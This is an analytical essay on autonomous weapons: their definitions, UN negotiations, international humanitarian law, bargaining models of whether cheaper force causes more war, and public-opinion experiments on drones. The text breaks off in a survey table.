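# Autonomous weapons and the threshold for using force: the case for international red lines

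## What autonomous weapons are and what critics say they change

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Navies have used simple ones for decades to shoot down incoming missiles. Cheap drones, better sensors and machine learning now make it possible to build autonomous weapons that hunt for vehicles or people, and AI-assisted weapons with partial autonomy have already been used in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, according to a March 2026 Reuters report in ThePrint. Since 2014 governments have discussed limits in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that decides by consensus. In November 2026 they agreed to open a path towards an international agreement, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), though states that have the technology,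 including the United States and Russia, remain reluctant to accept a binding one.

Critics' central charge is that these weapons lower the threshold for using force. They argue that with no soldier at risk and nobody who has to pull a trigger, leaders and commanders will attack for weaker reasons. Whether that is true depends a good deal on the weapon and on who is making the decision.

### Where the human decision sits

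The US Navy's Phalanx is an autonomous weapon, a radar-guided gun on a warship's deck that finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself once the crew has switched it on. The American MQ-9 Reaper is a remotely piloted drone. A crew on the ground, often thousands of kilometres away, flies it over a satellite link and releases each missile. Lavender, an Israeli program, is an AI targeting system, meaning software that proposes or ranks targets while a human formally approves each attack. Israeli intelligence officers told journalists in 2024 that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants and that officers then approved the strikes. The Israeli military disputes that account.

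With the Reaper, a person picks the target and fires. With Lavender, according to the officers, software picks the target and a person approves it. The crew of a ship with a Phalanx decides only to turn the system on.

Lawyers and engineers usually describe human control over a weapon in terms of a loop. Reitinger (2026), in *Warfare*, gives the common version. A weapon with a human *in* the loop, such as an ordinary pistol, does not work without a human act. With a human *on* the loop, the system can do some things by itself while a person supervises and can always step in. A weapon with the human *out* of the loop selects and engages targets after activation without human intervention.

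These categories can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a commander can switch on and off a sentry gun that fires at anything moving inside a given area. Reitinger thinks the off switch does not put a human on the loop, because the gun still selects and engages the targets, but concedes that the difference is one of degree. The US Department of Defense avoids the problem by defining autonomous weapons as those that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, including weapons that an operator supervises and can override. That definition seems more useful, because a sailor with two seconds to veto a Phalanx burst is nominally on the loop but has little control over the weapon.

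### Why states disagree on the definition

The American wording is close to what the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the standard view, which many states, humanitarian organisations and campaigners share. This definition is so broad that it includes missile interceptors, missiles that home on enemy radar, and even landmines. Read literally, it would also cover a combat dog. A government that owns such weapons has a reason to resist any ban based on this definition.

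In 2017 British military doctrine defined "autonomous" narrowly, reserving the word for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Few if any machines could meet that test, and the same document stated that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. Lundgren and Wood conclude that the definition, which Britain softened in 2022, appears to have served a political aim.

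Scholars have also defined autonomous weapons narrowly. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022 that an autonomous weapon must at least be able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal, and may also be able to change the rules by which it does so. Lundgren and Wood object that no army could test such a weapon as the law requires before fielding it, so the definition would make autonomous weapons unlawful from the start. The objection is strong against a weapon that keeps learning in the field, but it overstates what Taddeo and Blanchard require, because their definition makes the ability to change rules optional.

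In September 2026 the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), where states discuss these weapons, finally agreed on a working description. It largely follows the American definition but adds that the system must be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Those words do not appear in the corresponding passage of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft from the previous December. The added condition excludes fewer systems than it appears to, because, as Lundgren and Wood point out, a system built only to hit missiles can still kill people when the debris lands on a town.

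A United Nations transcript of the closing session records two understandings, stated by the chair before the adoption, that matter more in deciding which weapons the description covers. First, the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers meant it for. The group had considered proposals based on purpose or primary function and did not adopt them. Second, naming a category of targets does not by itself take a weapon outside the description. Personnel who pick out a particular enemy formation have chosen the targets, but if they tell the weapon to attack tanks and it determines which tanks, the weapon has chosen them. States still disagree about what should follow from the text. Türkiye recorded that it regarded the text as descriptive and opposed using it as a step towards a binding treaty.

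### Meaningful human control

Because the category is so wide, many proposals for limits rely instead on the idea of meaningful human control. This means that a person has enough understanding, time and power to intervene that they can direct an attack and answer for it. For example, a missile that searches a patch of open sea for two minutes and a drone that circles over a city for a day can both attack without a human decision after launch, but only the person who launched the missile has a fair idea of what it will hit.

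The phrase is popular partly because it is vague. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook calls the standard useless and potentially harmful until someone specifies what it means in practice. Cook proposes judging weapons by time, geography and discernment. These criteria are a sensible start, since the missile and the drone differ on at least the first two, but they don't establish how much time or how large an area is too much.

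States disagree about how much human control to require. At a September 2026 preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria insisted that humans must always remain in control, while Russia accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to choose its forms and methods. The United States has resisted fixed thresholds that could constrain military operations, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. The experts settled on the phrase "control and human judgment", without "meaningful". According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye immediately stated for the record that this does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

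### Two bodies of law

The United Nations Charter governs when a state may resort to force. It forbids states to use or threaten force against one another, except in self-defence against an armed attack or when the Security Council authorises action. International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how the parties fight once a conflict has begun, and it binds the aggressor and the victim alike. Three IHL principles come up constantly in this debate. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, traces them to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the main legal text it uses.

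Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. It also protects soldiers who are surrendering or are too wounded or sick to defend themselves. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A commander may therefore lawfully order some attacks knowing that civilians will die. Precautions are duties of care before and during an attack, such as doing everything feasible to verify the target and choosing the means that will harm civilians least.

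The article *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that these rules mostly regulate how weapons are used. An anti-tank weapon that recognises armour by radar might strike a bulldozer, so the commander has to judge where to use it. It would be a poor choice near a building site but no problem in an empty desert. This argument is persuasive for weapons aimed at objects, but weapons aimed at people are a harder case. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack humans without a significant risk of violations, including against the wounded and the surrendering. The article replies that people surrender with recognisable gestures, which machines can detect, and that the law does not expect pilots or gunners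 to spot every incapacitated enemy from afar. But it also holds an infantryman in a trench to a higher standard, because he can see more. A small drone that picks out individual bodies at close range seems more like the infantryman than the gunner, so it should probably meet the higher standard.

None of this settles the threshold question. A weapon could comply with IHL in every single attack and still make wars more frequent.

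### Four claims about the threshold

"Lowering the threshold" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

Critics' most dramatic claim is that autonomous weapons will lead states to start more wars. Leaders weigh the deaths they expect among their own troops and the anger of voters at home. If machines are destroyed instead of soldiers being killed, more disputes may look worth fighting over. Few people ever make such decisions, and they make them rarely, so researchers can't test the claim just by counting cases. They have to rely on models, experiments on public support, and the history of earlier technologies.

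Within a conflict, by contrast, commanders order strikes repeatedly. Critics worry that they will send cheap drones against targets whose value or identity is too doubtful to have justified risking a pilot. Where armies or outside observers keep strike records, those records can provide direct evidence on this.

Critics also say autonomous weapons could speed up escalation after an incident, such as a false radar return or a collision between patrol boats. If both sides have delegated the decision to fire, an exchange could be over before any official hears of it. Autonomous weapons might also reduce escalation, since a government has less to avenge when it loses an uncrewed aircraft than when it loses a crew. Researchers study these effects mainly through war games and simulations.

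Critics' last claim is that autonomous weapons would make it easier for a government to use force against its own population. Police and soldiers sometimes refuse orders to shoot protesters, and autonomous weapons would remove that obstacle. The ICRC warns that anti-personnel autonomous weapons, if states develop them, risk being used in law enforcement. Human rights law allows force in law enforcement only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, a much stricter rule than any in IHL. Human Rights Watch adds that developing and training such systems would probably require mass surveillance. Direct evidence is scarce, and much of the argument rests on how other weapons have spread from battlefields to policing.

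### The other objections, and the case for the weapons

Critics also say that nobody would be responsible for unlawful killings. Criminal law generally requires a guilty mind, which a machine lacks, and it may seem unfair to blame operators for what they could not foresee. Reitinger answers that, with present technology, a human still decides to use the weapon and is a better candidate for blame than the tool.

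Some critics argue that autonomous weapons are dehumanising because they reduce a person to a pattern in sensor data and kill without any human having recognised the victim as a human being. This objection would apply even if the weapons never made a mistake.

Critics also fear an arms race in which each state builds autonomous weapons because its rivals might, and tests them less carefully to keep up. The ICRC is concerned that armed groups and criminals will acquire these weapons.

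Supporters argue that autonomous weapons can save soldiers' lives, because a machine can go first into a trench in a soldier's place. They also hope for fewer errors, because machines do not panic or take revenge. "They don't get hungry. They're not afraid," Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command said in 2005, in a remark that Reitinger quotes. Reitinger also cites research in which up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, and suggests that machines may be more transparent. But the weapons can be hacked, their software can be biased or faulty, and a fault can recur in every copy of a weapon. Whether errors would fall overall is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a gun that shoots at missiles and a drone that looks for men with rifles.

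Autonomy also has two tactical advantages. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a weapon that needs no link can keep operating. Autonomous weapons can also respond to attacks that come too fast for people to handle, which is why ships carry Phalanx.

Some of these benefits are hard to separate from the dangers. Leaders might be readier to fight because fewer of their soldiers would die. A weapon that resists jamming by operating without a radio link also can't be called off remotely.

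### What the evidence can test

Formal models can show whether given assumptions about what states lose by fighting lead to more war, but not whether leaders reason that way. Experiments can isolate a single factor, such as whether a soldier is at risk, though the participants are seldom people who order attacks and nobody dies as a result of their choices. War games put experienced players into crises that have never happened, and the results can depend on the players and the scenario. Surveys measure what people think of the weapons. Ethical and legal argument can establish that a practice would be wrong or unlawful regardless of public opinion, but it cannot be used to predict how often states will go to war. The record of recent wars shows real decisions, but much of it is secret, and there is no comparison war without the weapons. Past weapons treaties show which limits states have accepted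 and kept, though the weapons they covered may have been easier to define or give up than autonomous ones.

Much of the older evidence concerns remotely piloted drones such as the Reaper. These drones keep their crews out of danger, so studies of them are fairly useful for assessing claims about the effects of reducing risk to a country's own soldiers. They are much less useful for claims about machine speed or the absence of a human decision, because a crew still decides on every missile. They may also understate autonomy's effect on the number of strikes, since each remotely piloted aircraft needs people to fly it and trained crews are scarce. American drone campaigns were also mostly against armed groups with little air defence, so they are an uncertain guide to a war between states.

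## Models of why cheaper force could mean more war

The claim that autonomous weapons will lead to more wars rests on the premise that leaders lose support when soldiers die. A president who expects thousands of military funerals needs a reason for war that voters will still accept a year later, and most disputes don't provide one. If machines do the fighting, a president can keep voters' support with a weaker reason.

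Sparing soldiers' lives can make a leader more willing to go to war only if the prospect of their deaths was a constraint, and it constrains some leaders much more than others. The Russian government kept fighting in Ukraine for years despite enormous losses, so replacing its infantry with machines might not have made it much more willing to invade. A leader who faces elections has more to gain from the replacement. If the mechanism is real, it is probably strongest in democracies, which counts against seeing these weapons mainly as a danger in the hands of dictators.

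The machine-learning researchers Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) build a broader warning on this mechanism in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*. They assume, optimistically in their view, that autonomous weapons will comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than human soldiers would. They argue that the danger remains even then, and that it grows as the weapons improve, because better weapons can replace more soldiers.

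They also argue that a rise in the number of conflicts could outweigh the lives saved in each one, but the rise would have to be large. If machines cut the deaths in an average war by 40%, wars would have to become about 67% more frequent before total deaths returned to the old level. Autonomous weapons could therefore cause more wars and still reduce total deaths.

The effect depends on the opponent's relative strength. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect more "low intensity" clashes between roughly equal powers, each of which could escalate. They expect less protest at home against wars of aggression when the opponent is much weaker. The weaker side can no longer deter an invasion by threatening to kill the invader's troops, so it may turn to terrorism, assassination and attacks on civilians.

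Their main remedy is to forbid sending autonomous weapons into combat without a meaningful human presence on the same battlefield. This follows from the argument that leaders hold back because of the danger to their own people. It is also hard to ask of soldiers, who would be there partly so that their possible deaths deter leaders from war. This remedy differs from meaningful human control. A Reaper crew controls every missile and is in no danger, so requiring a human to approve each attack would do almost nothing to address the casualty argument.

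### Why a cheap war might still not happen

The casualty argument covers only one side's decision. But the other side can see that its rival now has less to lose from war, and can offer more to avoid one. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why wars keep happening despite the losses they cause. Because of those losses, there is nearly always some settlement that both sides would prefer to war. Fearon argued that only two things can stop rational leaders from finding it. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a motive to lie about it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the bargain.

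A small example shows how this affects the casualty argument. Two states dispute a prize worth 1. The attacker would win a war with probability 0.6, so war is worth 0.6 to the attacker, minus its cost of fighting. The defender would win with probability 0.4 and bear a cost of 0.1, so war is worth 0.3 to the defender.

If the attacker's cost is 0.2 and the defender knows it, war is worth 0.4 to the attacker. Any split that gives the attacker between 0.4 and 0.7 leaves both sides at least as well off as fighting, and the width of that range, 0.3, is the sum of the two sides' costs. The defender offers 0.4 and the attacker accepts. If machines cut the attacker's cost to 0.1, the defender has to offer 0.5, and the attacker still accepts. When everyone knows the costs, cheaper force changes the split but does not cause war.

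War becomes possible when the defender doesn't know the attacker's cost of fighting. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) set out Fearon's version of this model in *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal theory. One side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer without knowing the other's cost of fighting. A generous offer avoids war but gives away too much if the other side would have settled for less, while a smaller offer risks war. They cite Geoffrey Blainey's account of Joseph of Austria, who quietly sent troops into Bavaria in January 1778, believing wrongly that Frederick of Prussia, who was old and had gout, would not fight.

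In the example, let the attacker's cost be equally likely to fall anywhere between a low value a and a high value b. The defender offers x. Attackers whose cost is below 0.6 − x will refuse and fight. Call this cut-off t. If the attacker accepts, the defender keeps 1 − x, which is 0.1 + t more than war would have brought. The chance of acceptance is (b − t)/(b − a). The defender therefore wants to make this product as large as possible:

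(0.1 + t) × (b − t)/(b − a)

The terms 0.1 + t and b − t add up to the same total for any t, so their product is largest when they are equal, which gives t = (b − 0.1)/2. If that value is below a, the defender sets t at a, and every attacker accepts. Otherwise the chance of war is (t − a)/(b − a). If the defender's cost is different, it replaces the 0.1.

| Attacker's cost | Average | Defender's cost | Best offer | Chance of war |
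|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 25% |
| 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 37.5% |
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.525 | 37.5% |

From the top row to the one below it, the attacker's average cost halves and the chance of war rises from zero to 25%, as critics of autonomous weapons predict. But suppose the attacker's cost had originally been anywhere from 0 to 0.4, which has the same average as the top row. Halving it to a range of 0 to 0.2 then reduces the chance of war from 37.5% to 25%. If the defender also acquires machines and halves its own cost, the chance returns to 37.5%.

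In all four rows, the chance of war is 3/4 − (m + d)/(4w), or zero if that is negative, where m is the attacker's average cost, d is the defender's cost and w is half the width of the attacker's cost range. The chance therefore depends on the sum of both sides' costs relative to the defender's uncertainty. Cheaper force raises the risk of war if that uncertainty stays the same, and lowers it if the uncertainty shrinks faster than the costs.

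Autonomous weapons would probably reduce a rival's uncertainty about how much a war's casualties would matter to a government. The rival can roughly estimate how many soldiers an invasion would kill but can't easily tell how much the government minds those deaths. If machines halve the expected deaths, they halve the loss as the government sees it, whether it minds a lot or hardly at all, so the range of losses the rival has to consider narrows. When that happens, one side's adoption makes war less likely. Erik Gartzke, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, makes a related point in *Blood and robots* (2019). The value of lost machines may be easier to predict than the value of lost lives, and losses that both sides can predict should lead to bargains.

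The attacker, however, gains from its lower costs. When its cost range falls from 0–0.4 to 0–0.2, the defender's offer rises from 0.45 to 0.55. There are fewer wars because the defender gives up more to avoid them, so counting only wars would show an improvement even though the defender is worse off.

### Uncertainty about who would win

The example also depends on a harsh way of negotiating. If a mediator proposed to divide the prize 0.6 to 0.4, in line with each side's chance of winning, both sides would accept, no matter how much each minded fighting. Baliga and Sjöström show more generally that some procedure can always guarantee peace if the only secret is how much each side minds fighting.

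If the secret is military strength, none can. A strong state will sign only if it gets a large share, so a weak state has a reason to pretend to be strong. To keep the weak one honest, the larger share has to come with some risk of war. In the version with secrets on both sides, each state's hidden strength can move the odds of victory by up to a certain amount, and the chance of war, however the two sides negotiate, is at least

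1/2 − (combined costs of war)/(combined movement in the odds)

whenever this is above zero. Suppose each side's hidden strength can shift the odds by 30 percentage points, so that the combined movement is 0.6. With combined costs of 0.24, the chance of war can't fall below 10%. Halve the costs to 0.12 and the minimum becomes 30%.

This is the best support the formal models give the critics, because it doesn't depend on who makes the offer. It also seems to fit autonomous weapons. Satellites can be used to count tanks, but not to judge how well a drone's targeting software copes with jamming. Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that governments and manufacturers are often vague about what their systems can do, and recommend that states disclose their weapons' broad capabilities. In the model, disclosures would reduce the risk of war if rivals believed them, even if force stayed cheap.

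Still, these are models of two rational states that each act as one person and fight a single decisive war. A real leader bears only part of a war's losses and may underestimate how large they will be.

### Cheap threats and wars that drag on

Leaders use force, or threaten it, to back their demands, and weapons that lower the cost of war change which demands are worth making. In *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats*, Sterbenz and Trager (2019) use the standard condition that a state is willing to fight if p × v − c is above zero, where p is its chance of winning, v is the value it places on the prize and c is its cost of war. If p is 0.8 and c is 8, the state is willing to fight only for prizes worth more than 10. If autonomous weapons cut c to 2, that threshold falls to 2.5. Sterbenz and Trager expect powerful states with autonomous weapons to start threatening weaker states over issues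 that the powerful states previously let go.

They expect much less to change in a war against an equal. Most of the harm in such a war is the damage that the enemy can do at home, and sending drones instead of soldiers doesn't protect cities from missiles. Simmons-Edler and colleagues are more worried about equal powers, and the disagreement is over whether two such states could keep a fight limited to machines. If they could, small clashes would risk few lives and probably be common. If neither side can count on that, fear of escalation should still restrain both. Sterbenz and Trager treat whether a fight could be limited in this way as an open question.

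Scholars also disagree about whether threats that cost little to carry out are credible. States have traditionally shown resolve through costly actions, such as stationing a small "tripwire" force on a border, where its deaths would draw the whole country into the war. Gartzke argues that a state that sends robots shows very little resolve, and may even seem to care too little to risk anyone. Sterbenz and Trager reply that against a weak opponent such a threat is credible because it costs little to carry out. The Stanford political scientist Amy Zegart similarly argues in *Cheap fights, credible threats* (2018) that drones can make threats more believable because a state can keep them up for a long time and punish precisely. Her survey of 259 foreign military officers found that costly signals were less credible than theorists had assumed.

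Both sides seem right, but about different threats. When a state threatens to keep bombing a militia's camps, the militia's leader only has to believe that the state can sustain the bombing. A promise to defend an island "whatever it takes" will deter a nuclear-armed government only if that government believes the defender will accept thousands of deaths, and a fleet of drones is poor evidence of that.

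In the bargaining theory, each side learns from fighting what the other can do and how much it will bear, and they settle once they agree on how the rest of the war would go. Gartzke argues that they learn less about how much the other will bear when machines fight machines. A government that has lost only robots can build more instead of conceding. Gartzke therefore predicts that conflict will become more frequent but less decisive, and that the losing side, with no soldiers to kill on the battlefield, will attack civilians. Gartzke cites the Second World War as a precedent. Britain and the United States built bomber fleets partly to avoid the slaughter of the trenches, found that their crews could rarely hit military targets, and ended up bombing cities.

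Gartzke qualifies that prediction about frequency elsewhere in the same article, writing that automation will mainly change where conflicts occur. Some weak states and groups will see that they can't win and give in, while powerful states will use force in places that were previously not worth the trouble. The total number of conflicts could therefore rise or fall.

A doctoral dissertation from the American policy institute RAND comes closest to modelling autonomous weapons directly. Its author wrote it in 2023, and RAND published *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* in July 2026. The model is a game in which major powers confront each other over a third country. Autonomous weapons can make war more likely there by improving the prospects of success, by reducing the economic costs of war, or by increasing the political benefits of fighting. None of the three effects is certain, and each would push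 American competitors only marginally towards attacking the third country. (A survey in the dissertation found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for an intervention.)

In the model, cheap force can also deter an attack, an effect the casualty argument leaves out. If the United States can mobilise cheaply and expects to win, its promise to defend the third country becomes more believable, and attacking that country becomes less attractive. The RAND dissertation recommends that the United States invest in cheaper mobilisation and better odds of winning, not in making the fighting itself less expensive. This can be reconciled with Sterbenz and Trager's apparently conflicting claim that cheap mobilisation proves little to a strong opponent. Even if it proves little about a government's determination, it can still help, because a defender that can arrive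 quickly and at low cost needs less determination to do so.

### Machines alongside soldiers

All of these models assume that machines can substantially cut the cost of war. One reply is that so far they mostly haven't, because they work alongside soldiers more than they replace them. Gartzke compares machines and soldiers to tanks and infantry, which are more useful together. *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the war in Ukraine has caused hundreds of thousands of casualties despite the widespread use of drones. The post also quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's deputy prime minister, as saying "We strive for full autonomy."

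The reply is strong for invasions. Someone has to hold a captured town, search its houses and deal with its inhabitants, and a leader who plans to do that with today's machines should still expect to lose soldiers. The reply is weak for raids and air strikes, which a state can already carry out without sending anyone. The casualty argument also holds for wars that still involve soldiers, as long as machines reduce expected deaths enough to tip some decisions that were already close. So machines that supplement soldiers could lead to more small attacks without many more conquests.

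*Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, a RAND paper by Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, lists lower costs of aggression as one of the six. It concludes that none is likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders tend to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight limit the risk. These are good reasons to doubt that cheap drones would start a war between the United States and China, but they offer little reassurance to a weak country with a powerful neighbour and no nuclear weapons.

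The reply that these weapons only supplement human troops may also stop being true. Gartzke notes that empires became expensive to hold partly because controlling a population takes so many people. He suggests that cheap ground robots could patrol occupied territory at a much lower cost, and if they do, conquest will become cheaper too.

### Force that ought to be cheaper

Some uses of force are justified, and reducing the risk to soldiers makes those easier too. In 1993, American troops were in Somalia as part of a mission that had begun by protecting famine relief. After a warlord's fighters killed 18 of them in Mogadishu, President Clinton decided to withdraw. The mission might have lasted longer if machines had been able to do the job. Fear of losing soldiers can keep a government from stopping a massacre as well as from starting a bad war. The casualty argument therefore predicts more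 force, but a further argument is needed to show that the additional force would be worse than what it replaces.

In the bargaining example where the attacker's cost of fighting lies between 0 and 0.4, giving machines only to the victim of its demands halves the victim's cost from 0.1 to 0.05. The victim's best offer then falls from 0.45 to 0.425, and the chance of war rises from 37.5% to about 44% because the victim concedes less. Many people would accept a higher risk of war in return for smaller concessions if the attacker had no right to the prize, and international law, which allows self-defence and forbids aggression, tends to support that view.

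Critics can answer that the prospect of losses deters bad uses of force more than good ones. A country under invasion will usually fight whatever the casualties, because the alternative is so bad, but leaders drop wars of choice when the expected losses look too high. If so, reducing those losses will add mostly wars of choice. This argument is reasonable for self-defence, but it doesn't work for rescue, which is also a choice and which governments often decline. Rescue may need people on the ground in any case. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that human troops can improve the humanitarian side of an occupation and show a commitment to the rules of war, and that war crimes are easier to hide when fewer people are present.

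Leaders also nearly always believe, or at least say, that their own wars are justified. When a war is likely to kill many of their own soldiers, they have to test that belief against voters' willingness to lose sons and daughters. The test is crude, and Somalia suggests that it stops some good missions. But a government that removes it needs some other check on its judgement, such as a legislature that must approve strikes even when no soldiers are at risk.

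### Force against a state's own people

A government that turns its forces on its own population often worries most about whether the troops will obey. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the Chinese army's 38th Group Army against demonstrators in Beijing. In August 1991 members of the KGB's Alpha unit balked at storming the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Refusal doesn't always prevent a crackdown. The Chinese army replaced Xu, and its troops opened fire on the crowds that June. But a ruler who needs thousands of people to carry out a crackdown has to consider that some will refuse and that others may follow.

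An autonomous weapon can't refuse an order to fire into a crowd, but the crew of a remotely piloted drone can, even though they are also out of danger. The concern here is therefore the missing human decision and hardly the safety of the soldiers. Requiring human control would help address it, provided that the person has a real chance to refuse, but would do little about the casualty argument.

People would still have to build, maintain and deploy the machines, and any of them could refuse. But a ruler would need far fewer of them than the soldiers in a traditional crackdown, and could choose them for loyalty and keep them away from the victims. Engineers could program the weapons not to fire on unarmed crowds, but whoever controls the software could remove the restriction. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that machines able to replace ground troops threaten representative government unless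 the machines are safeguarded against both tyrannical use and sabotage. Sabotage should worry rulers too, since a small group that gained control of the machines could use them for a coup.

Gartzke extends the argument to domestic politics, while calling it highly speculative. Gartzke suggests that democracy grew partly because large populations were difficult to coerce and easy to govern by consent. Elites also had to make concessions to ordinary people because they needed them as workers and soldiers. If machines can do the work, the fighting and the policing, that bargain weakens. The logic is the same as in the dispute between two states, where the side that could fight more cheaply got a better offer without fighting. A government that can easily put down any protest has less reason to make concessions, so people could lose influence over it even if the machines never fire on anyone.

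## Experiments on willingness to use force when no soldier is at risk

The casualty argument assumes that voters will accept a war more readily if it puts none of their own soldiers in danger. Opinion polls seem to support this. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) cites a CBS and New York Times poll from September 2014, when Americans were debating how to fight Islamic State, in which 71% favoured air strikes in Iraq and only 39% favoured sending ground troops. But 66% favoured sending military advisers, who would have been near the fighting. People may have thought advisers would be especially useful, or that they would be safe, but the poll doesn't show which.

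In these experiments, researchers give randomly assigned groups the same story with one detail changed. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the changed detail is the reason.

### Drones, crewed aircraft and ground troops

For *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015), Walsh and Schulzke recruited more than 3,000 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read one of twelve mock news stories about a planned American attack in Yemen. The stories combined three kinds of attack (by drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops) with four aims: fighting terrorists, punishing a state that threatened oil shipments, stopping mass killings, and saving a government from violent overthrow.

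Readers supported drone attacks more than attacks by ground troops, whatever the aim. They also preferred drones to crewed aircraft, except for stopping mass killings, where crewed aircraft got the most support. The differences were small. Average answers in every group lay between "somewhat disapprove" and "somewhat approve", and replacing troops with drones changed support by about as much as support differed between women and men.

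The exception for mass killings is a problem for people who hope that drones will make rescue missions easier. Participants preferred drones to ground troops for these missions, but a government that could already send crewed aircraft would have gained no support by sending drones instead. Walsh and Schulzke couldn't explain why.

For their 2018 book, Walsh and Schulzke repeated the terrorism experiment with a better sample, 1,000 adults whom the polling firm YouGov selected to resemble the American population, and with another 1,202 people from Mechanical Turk. They registered their plan of analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Respondents rated the attack on a seven-point scale. In the YouGov sample, after adjusting for age, party and other traits, the odds of a higher rating were 28% lower for ground troops than for drones. If half of those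 who read about drones gave a rating above some level, about 42% of those who read about troops would do so. On Mechanical Turk, the figure for troops would be about 39%. Without the adjustments, the effect in the YouGov sample was a little smaller and the evidence for it was weak.

Participants in both samples supported the use of drones and crewed aircraft about equally. This matters because most drone strikes replace strikes that an air force could have carried out with pilots.

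Readers of the ground-troops story expected more American casualties than readers of the drone story, but about the same chance of success and of civilian deaths. This suggests that concern for soldiers explains the gap. However, the drone story stated that no American personnel would be at risk, while the ground-troops story did not mention risk, so Walsh and Schulzke were partly testing the effect of that statement.

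A separate experiment in the book avoids the problem. Walsh and Schulzke showed a representative sample of Americans pairs of attack plans and asked which they preferred. The plans differed in six ways, including the weapon, the aim and the likely civilian deaths, but did not mention military casualties. Again, people preferred drones to ground troops but had no significant preference between drones and crewed aircraft. A high risk of civilian deaths, or a better chance of success, affected their choices more than the weapon did. Republicans supported the attacks more than Democrats did, but supporters of both parties preferred drones to troops. In *Prone to Drone*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, Shelby similarly found that people thought drones less risky than ground forces and were more willing to support force as a result.

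An effect of this size could change a decision only when the public was almost evenly split. Walsh and Schulzke note that more than 70% of Americans supported the invasion of Iraq in 2003, so President Bush did not need to use more drones to win them over. But Iraq may be a misleading example, because leaders seldom propose wars they expect to be unpopular. There is therefore little polling on the plans they dropped for fear of casualties, which are the ones they would be most likely to revive if they had safer weapons.

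### Letting the weather choose the weapon

McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, identified a more basic problem with comparing drones and troops, which is that the two groups of participants may be judging different wars even though the researchers changed only a few words. Leaders may choose drones for conflicts in which ground forces would be in particular danger, and participants who read about drones may guess this. Participants who read that paratroopers are going in may also imagine a longer war with larger aims, and dislike the plan for that reason.

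McDonald and Walsh therefore ran three new experiments in which they led participants to believe that the weather had determined whether the attack would use drones or ground troops. Participants then had no reason to infer anything about the enemy or the president's intentions from the choice of weapon. Under these conditions, support for the attack no longer differed between drones and troops.

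This change of design matters because critics claim that the public will be readier to attack if its government acquires drones and nothing else changes. The weather experiments come closer to testing this, and they suggest that much of the earlier difference came from what people assumed about the mission. FORRT's *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the result as a failed replication of the 2018 book. That label is a little blunt, since McDonald and Walsh changed the design on purpose.

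The original experiments may still show fairly well how voters react to real announcements. A president who announces drone strikes is also telling voters that the war will probably be limited, and they may like that. Drones would then help leaders win support for a war, though not because they put fewer soldiers at risk. The weather experiments also don't prove that safety has no effect, because the original effect was small and small effects are easy to miss.

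The RAND dissertation found that robots did not significantly change Russians' support for an intervention, which also counts against a large effect. Moral arguments influenced their support the most. Russians may be wary of criticising a military operation in a survey, which could hide an effect. Still, Americans in the experiment with paired plans also cared more about some other features of an attack, such as civilian deaths, than about whether soldiers or machines carried it out.

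### Sending an aircraft, shooting one down and hitting back

Support for a planned attack is only one part of the threshold for using force. In 2016 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, surveyed people about three decisions in a territorial dispute for *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*. Half of the respondents read about drones and half about crewed aircraft. CNAS first asked whether they would send their own aircraft into the disputed area, with a 50% chance of losing it. It then asked whether they would shoot down an aircraft sent by the other country. The last question was whether, after losing one of their own aircraft, they would shoot down the next military aircraft the other country flew there, crewed or uncrewed.

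These are the shares of 259 Americans from Mechanical Turk who approved:

| Decision | Drone | Crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Send own aircraft into the disputed area | 52% | about 42% (possibly 10%) |
| Shoot down the other country's aircraft | 72% | 45% |
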